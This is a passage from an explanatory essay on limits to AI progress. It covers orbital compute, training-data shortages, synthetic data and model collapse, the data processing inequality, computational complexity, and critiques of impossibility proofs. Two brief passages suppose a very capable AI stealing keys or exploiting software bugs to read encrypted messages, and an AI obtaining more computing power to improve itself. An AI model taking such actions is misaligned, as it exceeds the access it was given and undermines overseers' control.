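Nobody can replace a broken chip in orbit. Meta's experience on the ground suggests that about 9 percent of chips fail each year, which would leave 0.91^5, or 62 percent, working after five years. A company on Earth would also have to buy replacement chips, but it could plug them into its existing power and cooling equipment. Forethought therefore adds 38 percent to the cost of everything except the chips, and the table already includes this increase.

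Radiation looks easier to manage. Google exposed its chips to a proton beam and found no permanent faults at 20 times the dose a shielded satellite would receive in five years. Radiation can still force a computer to restart. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) argues that this hardly matters for inference because another satellite can redo the interrupted work within seconds.

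Training a large model in orbit is much harder than running one, because training requires the satellites to exchange data constantly. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) compares a one-gigawatt data center on the ground with 8,000 satellites joined by laser links like those SpaceX's satellites use now. Even in the better of two arrangements, the satellite network could carry only about 1/3,000 as much data between its two halves as the ground network could. By van Berkel's rough estimate, training would cost more than 100 times as much in orbit as on the ground. Links 100 times faster would close much of the gap, but he thinks the satellite network would still be inferior. Inference could work well, since a single satellite might hold a whole model.

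A large constellation also creates problems for others. Amazon's satellite subsidiary, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all opposed SpaceX's application, and the objections included the risk of collisions and of satellites not being disposed of properly. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tons of satellites burning up each year changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by 1.5°C. Musk has talked of launching a million tons a year, nearly all of which would eventually come back down. Regulators could limit the plan well before it reaches that scale. Current approvals allow 145 Starship launches a year, which Forethought estimates is enough for about 0.5 GW of computing.

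Musk has predicted that space will be the cheapest place for AI computing within two or three years. No law of physics rules this out, but launch prices make it unlikely. Google expects them to fall below $200 per kilogram only by the mid-2030s. Forethought expects orbital data centers to remain a negligible share of computing until at least 2030 but thinks they could make up much of the new capacity in the decade after. SpaceX itself warned in a securities filing that the timeline for launching 100 GW a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

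## How much training data there is and what it can teach

A larger data center can train a better model only if its owner also has enough data. Most training data so far has been text published on the web. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3 percent a year. The compute that developers spend on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, grows much faster, at about 4x a year.

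### How data needs grow with compute

The Chinchilla scaling law predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues explain the three terms in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). E is the loss from the part of language that nobody could predict. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to many small training runs. If the data stops growing, a bigger model can shrink only the second term, so the loss can never fall below E + B/D^β.

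Training takes about 6ND FLOP, and the best balance is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D/20 for N gives

D = √(20 × training compute / 6)

The amount of training data needed grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows 4x a year, the data needed doubles every year. The 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion tokens. The largest datasets developers had disclosed by 2024 contained about 15 trillion.

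### The stock of public text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) estimates how much text the public web contains. It puts Google's index at about 250 billion pages, the average page at 7,000 bytes of plain text and the average token at 4 bytes, which works out to about 440 trillion tokens. Accounting for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

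Much of that text is too poor to use. Based on filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues think developers can train on 10 to 40 percent of it after removing duplicates. Developers can also reuse the good text. Keeping a fifth and training on it three or four times would be equivalent to having 300 to 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised study, estimates this effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

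Training datasets had been growing 2.4x a year. If that continues, Villalobos and colleagues expect them to match the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, when training runs would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. This would happen about a year earlier if developers trained on five times as many tokens per parameter as the scaling law recommends. Many developers exceed the recommended ratio because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

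Companies no longer disclose the size of their datasets, but the formula gives a rough estimate. The estimate of 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos implies about 58 trillion tokens, or fewer if much of the compute went to reinforcement learning. Two more years of growth at 2.4x per year would bring the total to about 330 trillion tokens, so the forecast of 2028 still looks reasonable.

Elon Musk goes further and claims that AI training has already exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge", quoted in TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. Taken literally, this conflicts with the estimates above. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens is about 3 percent of the indexed web, and about 15 percent of the fifth of it worth keeping. His claim may be closer to the truth for the best text, such as books and reference works.

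The shortage is also worse in some languages than others. Chinese accounts for only 1.3 percent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If the same share applies to tokens, the indexed web has fewer than 7 trillion tokens of Chinese. The Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

Epoch AI's wider range for 2030, 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, includes images, video and audio. The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens for each image or second, they add about 400 trillion tokens. The top of the range combines several generous assumptions:

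1. The web holds 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video.
2. This total doubles by 2030, to 12 quadrillion.
3. Developers keep the best fifth, or 2.4 quadrillion.
4. They train on it ten times, which makes about 20 quadrillion.

Even a large new source of data delays a shortage only briefly while demand grows exponentially. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, tripling the stock would postpone the shortage by ln 3 / ln 2.4, or 1.25 years. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding private messages and closed social networks would delay it by about a year and a half, and they call using that data a grave violation of privacy. It is also unclear how much training on video improves a model's command of language.

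### Using the same text more than once

Villalobos and colleagues' allowance for repetition rests on an earlier formula in which each extra pass through the data helps less than the one before but never does harm. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters. Too many passes made the models worse, because they overfitted, learning details of their training text that do not carry over to new text. The simplest formula that describes the results adds a penalty to the Chinchilla law:

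L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of extra passes and P a constant. Larger models and smaller datasets increase the penalty. In one test with 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, the best choice under the original Chinchilla law was a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten passes. Under a more detailed version of the new formula, it was a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes, which reduced perplexity from 20.4 to 17.7. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better.

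Kim and colleagues studied how much a developer could get from a fixed dataset with unlimited compute. They used a much stronger penalty than usual on large parameter values, which reduces overfitting, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. The usual methods would have needed 5.17 times as much data to match the result, even with unlimited compute. In another test, training this way on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text gave better results than training normally on 73 billion.

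These methods substitute compute for data, which is useful because the industry's compute is growing faster than its supply of data. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) derives the same tradeoff from prices, finding that as data becomes more expensive, the cheapest plan shifts toward smaller datasets and more passes over them. The main doubt is whether the savings hold at larger scale. Kim and colleagues expect them to persist with more data, but their main dataset of 200 million tokens was 75,000 times smaller than the largest disclosed training datasets.

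### Buying data

Companies also pay for data they can't collect from the open web. By 2024 OpenAI had signed licenses with publishers including Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media. In July 2026 the Chinese business site 钛媒体 reported that AI companies were buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million (*AI公司，批量抢购旧书*).

Other suppliers make data to order. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that Snorkel AI was recently valued at over $3.5 billion. In the company's project with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patient records, then refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labeled by hand. The resulting model identified patients' HER2 type, which affects cancer treatment, with 93 percent accuracy. Another company, Mecka AI, recruits people to record themselves making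 coffee or repairing machines, and sells the recordings to makers of humanoid robots.

Such purchases can fill gaps in a model's knowledge but can't replace the web. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Models can produce text far more cheaply, so the question is what a model can learn from it.

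### The data processing inequality

People often say that a model can't be better than its data, and a theorem called the data processing inequality seems to prove it. Let X be the facts that someone wants to learn, D the data and Z the trained model. The mutual information I(X; D) measures, in bits, how much D reduces uncertainty about X. If training uses nothing except D and random numbers, then

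I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that D and Z together provide about X can be written in two ways:

I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The vertical bar means "given". Someone who already has D learns nothing more about X from Z, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; D).

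The theorem rules out learning new facts about the world without new observations. If nobody has measured the depth of a certain lake, and nothing in the data depends on that depth, no amount of training will reveal it.

But a model can learn more from its data than any one of the people who wrote it knew, because the bound applies to the whole dataset. If 100 people independently estimate a quantity with the same typical error, the average of their estimates has a tenth of that error.

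A model can also work out consequences that nobody has noticed. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so by Shannon's measure a chess program learns nothing beyond the rules. Yet DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces this paradox to an assumption that the learner has unlimited computing power. It proposes a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity, so synthetic data can be useful even when it adds no information in Shannon's sense.

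Some skeptics of rapid self-improvement accept this too. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that self-improvement is not near without a different kind of method, but acknowledges that processing can make existing information usable and that observation or independent verification can add more information.

### Tasks with checkable answers

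Li and colleagues extend the inequality to training that uses an outside signal S, such as a proof checker or the result of running a program:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

Synthetic data can then help as long as S provides something that the data did not. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model's attempts vary randomly, and a program marks them and selects among them. DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry used checkable mathematics to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

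Strictly, the second formula doesn't explain success in pure mathematics. The axioms determine which proofs are valid, so a proof checker gives a learner that has the axioms no new information in Shannon's sense. The limited computing power that Finzi and colleagues describe explains that success better. Li and colleagues' account fits best when the signal comes from the world, such as a measurement or a customer's reaction.

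A checker that changes along with the model stops being useful. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether answers met a user's requirements, then repeatedly retrained it on its own judgments. It became stricter each time until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers had stayed the same.

Generating the data also takes compute. Epoch AI considered a company that trains a new model with ten times the compute of its current one, on text that the current model writes. The new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters. Epoch AI assumes that step-by-step reasoning makes the current model's text ten times as expensive but good enough to train its successor. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and training takes 6. For each token, and for each parameter of the current model, the company therefore spends

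- 2 × 10 = 20 FLOP on writing the text
- 6 × 3.2 ≈ 19 FLOP on training with it

Synthetic data would thus double the cost of the run, which a company short of text could afford. Epoch AI calls the estimate very speculative and warns that gains may level off when checking is imperfect, as it usually is outside mathematics and programming.

### Model collapse

Models trained on other models' unchecked text can get worse with every generation. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare information disappears first. Suppose a model writes a million sentences, and a particular fact appears on average in one sentence per million. The chance that the fact never appears is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. If it doesn't appear, a successor trained only on those sentences can't recover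 it.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" reports an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Researchers trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and trained the next model on the continuations, repeating the process for several generations. The model trained on the real articles had an average perplexity of 34 (lower is better). When later generations trained on none of those articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers mixed a random 10 percent of the original data into each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

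Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't normally throw away old data. When they added each generation's output to the real data instead of replacing it, collapse didn't occur. A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from M numbers with variance σ², then produces M new numbers with the same variance around its estimate. If the new numbers replace the old ones, every generation adds σ²/M to the variance of the estimate, so the variance grows without limit. If the new numbers are added to the old ones, generation n moves the overall average only 1/n as far, so it adds σ²/(M × n²). Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds 1.65, the total variance stays below 1.65σ²/M. After 100 generations, the typical error is ten times the original with replacement and only 28 percent above it with accumulation.

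Newer theoretical results seem to differ on how harmful synthetic data is. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simple statistical model if synthetic data replaces all the real data, but finds that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

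Part of the disagreement is about how to define model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model can collapse without getting worse from one generation to the next. A company that has run out of text needs its models to improve, and unchecked synthetic data might teach them nothing even if it does no harm.

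Developers therefore have good reason to filter. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a process in which each round generates many candidate questions, selects a few, and gets the answers from a strong independent labeler. Each round then retrains the original model on all the verified data so far, so that one generation's errors don't pass directly to the next.

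### How much people learn from less

People learn language from far fewer words than models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day, a generous assumption, takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens contains about 12 trillion words, or 55,000 times as many.

People also learn by seeing. Twenty years of waking life is about 420 million seconds, or about 9 billion tokens at Epoch AI's 22 tokens per second of video. That is still 1,600 times less than the model's dataset. The conversion is crude, since 22 tokens can't hold everything a person sees in a second. Evolution has also prepared the brain to learn, and a person can choose what to look at or ask about.

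The comparison also favors people because a large model covers more languages, laws and chemical reactions than any person knows, and learning all of that would take much more than 220 million words. The gap still shows that a learner can develop general reasoning ability from a small fraction of the available text, so the coming shortage of text is a technology limit on present training methods.

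A tenfold improvement in data efficiency would close only a small part of the gap and would offset about 2.6 years of growth in demand. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 each year. Some of that gain comes from learning more from each token, but nobody knows how much.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Some writers expect a superintelligence to need hardly any data. In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), people decode a message that arrives at one bit per second. After about five hours, they notice that it has started to roughly repeat at the 16,385th bit. By comparing groups of 32 bits, they work out that it might be a picture. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that a fast enough thinker could learn an enormous amount from each observation. He claims that a superintelligence with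 a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

The blogger titotal disputed this in 2023. A calculation shows how little information the frames contain. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers a millimeter. Two frames show how fast the apple is moving. A third shows its acceleration, because the apple falls 1.1 centimeters farther in the second interval than in the first. Some constant acceleration will fit any three positions exactly, so checking that the acceleration is constant would take a fourth frame.

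In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with distance from the Earth's center, but over a fall of two centimeters it changes by less than one part in 100 million. The frames therefore can't be used to distinguish Newton's law from a constant pull. Relativity changes the apple's motion by roughly one part in a billion, or less than a tenth of the width of an atom over 1.1 centimeters. A pixel is about 100 million times larger than that difference.

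Bayes' rule says what such evidence can do:

odds after the frames = odds before × (probability of the frames under relativity / probability under Newton)

The ratio in brackets is almost exactly 1, so the frames barely change the odds. In terms of the data processing inequality, they contain almost no information about which theory is true.

Yudkowsky's claim could still be true in a weak sense, since a machine that lists every possible theory will eventually list general relativity, but it could do that without seeing an apple. How much weight it gives the theory depends on how simply it can express it. Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write down, and a programmer would use it to simulate a falling apple. A defender might reply that general relativity follows from quantum field theory and a single assumption about the particle that carries gravity, but three frames of an apple don't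 establish quantum field theory either.

Einstein reached general relativity largely by thinking, but he started from facts that the frames don't show, such as that the speed of light is constant and that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. The evidence that distinguished his theory from Newton's came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1919 astronomers photographed an eclipse and found that the Sun bends starlight by about the amount Einstein had calculated.

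## Problems that are hard for any computer

Some problems are too hard for any computer, however much data, energy and hardware it has. A problem is uncomputable if no program can solve every case of it, even with unlimited time and memory. It is intractable if programs can solve it, but the time they need grows so fast that large cases take longer than anyone could wait. People cite both kinds of problem as reasons AI must fall short of human intelligence, or stop improving soon after passing it.

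### Uncomputable problems

The program-checker that Turing proved impossible would have solved the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program eventually stops. His proof is short. Suppose someone has written a checker that is always right. A programmer could then use it to build another program, D, which works like this:

1. D reads the text of any program.
2. It runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input.
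3. If the answer is "stops", D runs forever. If the answer is "runs forever", D stops.

When D is given its own text as input, it runs forever if the checker answers that it stops, and it stops if the checker answers that it runs forever. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what programs compute, such as whether a program ever prints a particular word. *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (2025) cites both results as limits on verifying arbitrary systems. The two results rule out a universal test of whether software is safe, but engineers can write programs in a form that makes it easier to prove a particular program safe.

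Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory. A real computer that receives no outside input has a finite number of possible states, and if it ever returns to an earlier one, it will repeat itself forever. Someone could therefore find out whether a program halts by watching it for long enough. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, so this could take far longer than the universe has existed.

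The halting problem also rules out a perfect learner. The weak defense of the falling-apple claim involved a hypothetical machine that lists every possible theory. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff formalized this idea as Solomonoff induction, which considers every program whose output begins with the data seen so far. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2^-L, so each extra bit halves its weight. The method's prediction is the weighted average of what the programs output next. If some program generates the data, the method's total error stays below a fixed bound, even over an endless sequence.

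No computer can run the ideal method, because some programs print the right beginning and then compute forever without printing anything more, and nobody can identify all of them. Setting a time limit for each program fixes that but still leaves too many programs to run. There are about 10^30 programs exactly 100 bits long, and 100 bits is only about 13 characters of text. Any real machine, however intelligent, has to leave out nearly all the programs that the ideal method would consider.

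### Intractable problems

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with its size, n. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning at most about n^c steps for some constant c. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time.

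The traveling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. Its yes-or-no version is whether a route shorter than a given length exists. This version is in NP because anyone can check a proposed route by adding up its distances. Finding such a route looks much harder. With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, which is about 6 × 10^16 for 20 cities and 7 × 10^79 for 60. Better methods avoid trying every route, but every known exact method still takes exponentially many steps in the worst case.

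Faster hardware helps little when the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a computer that performs 10^15 steps a second would need 40 million years for n = 100. A computer a thousand times faster could reach only n = 110 in the same time.

The yes-or-no version of the traveling salesman problem is NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, which would mean that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it. Arguments that AI is impossible because some task is NP-complete therefore depend on a very plausible but unproven assumption.

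Some problems take exponential time whether or not P equals NP. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that one of them is working out who wins a game of Go from a given position with perfect play, under Japanese rules and on a board that can be any size. Programs have nevertheless played better than any human since the late 2010s, because they only have to make better moves than their opponents, not perfect ones.

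### Worst cases and typical cases

A proof that a problem is hard usually applies to methods that must give the exact answer in every case. People with a practical task can often accept an approximate answer or a method that doesn't work in every case.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, gives two records for the traveling salesman problem. Researchers have found the shortest route for cases with up to 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible one, a difference a delivery company would hardly notice. But if the distances can be arbitrary numbers that needn't fit on a map, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a route within even a thousand times the shortest length, unless P equals NP.

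Typical cases may also be much easier than the worst ones. Satisfiability, or SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables meets a list of conditions. It is NP-complete, and with 20 million variables there are 2^20,000,000 possible choices. Yet Gwern cites a planning program that solved a problem with 19.89 million variables and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds. The problem came from a satellite-scheduling benchmark, and practical problems like this have regularities that let a program skip most of the search. If every condition involves at most two variables, a fast algorithm always works.

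Training a neural network is a hard problem in the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest about networks with only two hidden units, the units between input and output. Deciding whether such a network can fit a given set of examples perfectly is NP-complete. Developers still train networks with billions of parameters because they don't insist on the smallest possible network or a perfect fit, and their data is far from the worst case.

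Some problems are hard in the typical case as well as the worst case, and cryptographers look for such problems. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far in concluding that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI.

### Searching for a key

Suppose an AI has intercepted an encrypted message and wants to find the 128-bit key by trying every possibility. There are 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, keys. If testing each key cost only the Landauer limit for erasing one bit at room temperature, the energy would be

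3.4 × 10^38 × 2.9 × 10^-21 J ≈ 9.8 × 10^17 J ≈ 270 TWh

This is roughly what all AI data centers would use in a year at their late-2025 capacity. Physics therefore permits the search.

A real test of a key takes many operations. Assume 1,000 of them, on chips that perform 10^13 operations per joule:

3.4 × 10^38 × 1,000 / 10^13 = 3.4 × 10^28 J

The world uses about 6.3 × 10^20 joules of energy a year in all forms, so trying every 128-bit key would take 54 million years' worth. On average, the right key turns up halfway through, which halves the energy needed. Even with chips a hundred times more efficient, a full search would take half a million years' worth of the world's energy. The obstacle to searching 128-bit keys is therefore a very large technology limit.

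Even the ideal machine could not try every 256-bit key. Erasing one bit for each of the 1.2 × 10^77 keys would take 3.3 × 10^56 joules, nearly three trillion times the energy the Sun will emit in its lifetime. Cooling the computer to 3 K, about the temperature of deep space, would reduce this only a hundredfold. A reversible computer could avoid using this energy, but even Lloyd's imaginary laptop would need 7 × 10^18 years at one operation per key.

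On a quantum computer, Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, finds one key among N in about 0.79 × √N steps, so a 128-bit key takes about 1.4 × 10^19 steps and a 256-bit key 2.7 × 10^38. At a billion steps a second, that is 460 years for the shorter key and about 10^22 years for the longer one. Present quantum computers are far slower than that, because each step has to run the whole cipher with error correction. Adding machines helps less than in a classical search, since 100 of them finish only ten times sooner. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better than Grover's at a search without structure. The gain can be much larger for problems with the right structure. For example, Shor's algorithm could factor large numbers in polynomial time, which would break the RSA encryption that many websites still use.

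All these figures assume that an attacker has to guess. Nobody has proved that a real cipher has no shortcut, and an attacker may not need one. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has got around encryption it could not break: intercepting computers in the mail, stealing keys and exploiting software bugs. A very capable AI could try all of these. So the calculation contradicts the claim that a superintelligence could guess any key, but it does not show that encrypted messages would be safe from one.

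### Complexity as a case against superintelligence

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, and Nathan Myhrvold, a former Microsoft executive, have both used complexity to argue that AI will not leave people far behind. Gwern reconstructs the argument in steps:

1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent belong to hard complexity classes.
2. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
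3. The most intelligent agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference, even in the long run.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks every premise is doubtful or false. An approximate solution can be good enough, and typical cases can be easier than the worst case, which undermines the first two premises. The third doesn't account for differences in speed and resources, which complexity classes deliberately exclude. If the number of steps grows as n³, for example, a machine a thousand times faster can solve a problem ten times as large in the same time.

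The last two fail wherever small advantages decide a contest or add up. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak chess rating of 2882 with Komodo, a program rated 3358 in 2016. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent per game. If no games were drawn, it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. AIs might also transform society without being better than people at any task, because anyone with enough hardware could run millions of copies.

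Naam's version is about self-improvement. If the effort of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI of intelligence 2 can design a successor of only √2 ≈ 1.4, or 70 percent of its own level. Gwern replies that the AI could at least copy itself, but a copy isn't an improvement. A bigger problem with the example is that, by the same rule, the human team, with intelligence 1, must have put in four units of effort to build the AI. With the same resources, the AI could put in eight units and design a successor of √8 ≈ 2.8, which could design one of 3.4, and so on toward a ceiling of 4. Naam is right that progress levels off in this model if resources stay fixed. Gwern's stronger reply is that a capable AI could obtain more computing power.

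A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *complexity no bar to ai* defends complexity as a decent rule of thumb, particularly if it measures the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. This is a reasonable correction to Gwern's essay. But applying the rule to AI research requires measuring how quickly improvements become harder to find, and no complexity class provides that number.

### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

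The most ambitious argument from complexity comes from a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists. In 2024 van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claimed to prove that no practical method can produce human-like AI by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, and make her task as easy as they can:

1. Human thinking is a form of computation, so some program behaves as people do.
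2. Ingenia can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them, with no errors or bias.
3. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.
4. She has to find a program no longer than some limit K, and it only has to do slightly better than chance. Even then, her method only has to succeed some of the time.

In symbols, the program A must satisfy

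Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s is the set of behaviors that people might show in s. If people might show any of 3 behaviors out of 100 possible ones, chance level is 3 percent. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than the inverse of some polynomial, such as 1/n².

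The proof depends on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given pairs of an input x and a one-bit answer y, the task is to tell whether some short, fast program predicts y perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this task is intractable under standard assumptions.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on new pairs. If the program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if repeated attempts failed, probably none does. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, contradicting Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method cannot exist, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like only until someone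 tests it rigorously.

Two months later, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto identified a gap in the proof. Ingenia's method only has to work on examples of human behavior, but the proof applies it to the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behavior may fail on those pairs without any contradiction.

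Encryption can produce patterns that are simple but hard to learn. Let x be a random number and y one bit of its encrypted form under a secret key. A short program that contains the key can predict y from x perfectly, but a machine would have to break the cipher to learn that program from examples. A person couldn't learn to predict y from the same examples either, so failing at this wouldn't make an AI less human-like.

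Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks computers can already do. Every step still holds if "human behavior" is replaced with "labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, yet programs learned to classify those photographs years ago. The same reasoning would imply that learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than average is intractable. He compares the mistake to declaring one particular SAT problem unsolvable because SAT in general is NP-complete.

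Van Rooij and colleagues might answer that human thinking is so general that its behavior is close to arbitrary. They do describe people as able to use arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems. Guerzhoy replies that this would need its own proof, which would have to overcome several difficulties:

- It would need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behavior.
- It could point to people carrying out complicated algorithms, but they usually do so on paper, and with the intermediate steps in the data the learning problem may become easy.
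- It would have to cover learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit human behavior, as those of some image-recognition networks suit photographs.

The theorem is also hard to reconcile with the performance of language models, if writing counts as behavior. Even the small model that reached a perplexity of 17.7 did far better than chance, since such models typically choose among tens of thousands of tokens. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that intractability concerns what happens as situations become more complex, so success at any fixed length doesn't refute the theorem. But for the same reason, it is difficult to infer from the theorem that today's systems must fail.

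Later publications have not closed the gap. Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. The same year, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* repeated the intractability claim in stronger terms. It predicted that the Sun will die before machine learning produces artificial general intelligence, but offered no new proof.

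*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language, so if producing them is intractable, either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event occurred. This makes it harder to believe that human-like intelligence is intractable to produce by any method. It doesn't directly refute van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behavior.

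Both sides agree that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. Guerzhoy says he has refuted the proof that human behavior is unlearnable, but has not shown that it is learnable.

### Gödel and the human mind

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer could check, leaves some true statement unprovable. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a person can see that such a statement is true even though a machine following the rules can't prove it, and concluded that the mind is not such a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, and *mind mechanism and materialism* (2025) includes it among the challenges to the view that the mind is a computer.

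The standard reply is that G is true only if F is consistent. A person can prove "if F is consistent, then G", but a machine following F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person would have to know that F is consistent. If F described all of the person's mathematical reasoning, it would be too complicated to check by inspection, and it might be inconsistent, since people make mistakes. An AI need not be perfectly consistent either, because programs can guess, make errors and correct them, as mathematicians do.

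Penrose concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce, but Gödel's theorem can't establish that claim about physics. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues instead that human-level AI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems we would have to model to build it. Even if nobody can write accurate equations for a brain, a machine might still reach the same abilities by a different design, just as Go programs surpassed the best players without a model of how those players think.

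## Proofs about what language models cannot do

The halting problem and the theory of intractable problems apply to every computer, but other theorems apply only to language models, or to the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all of them. Critics cite these theorems to argue that AI agents can't do complex work reliably, or that models will always make things up. Most of the mathematics is sound, but much of it describes a model that works alone, without tools, and gets no credit for saying "I don't know".

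### A fixed number of layers

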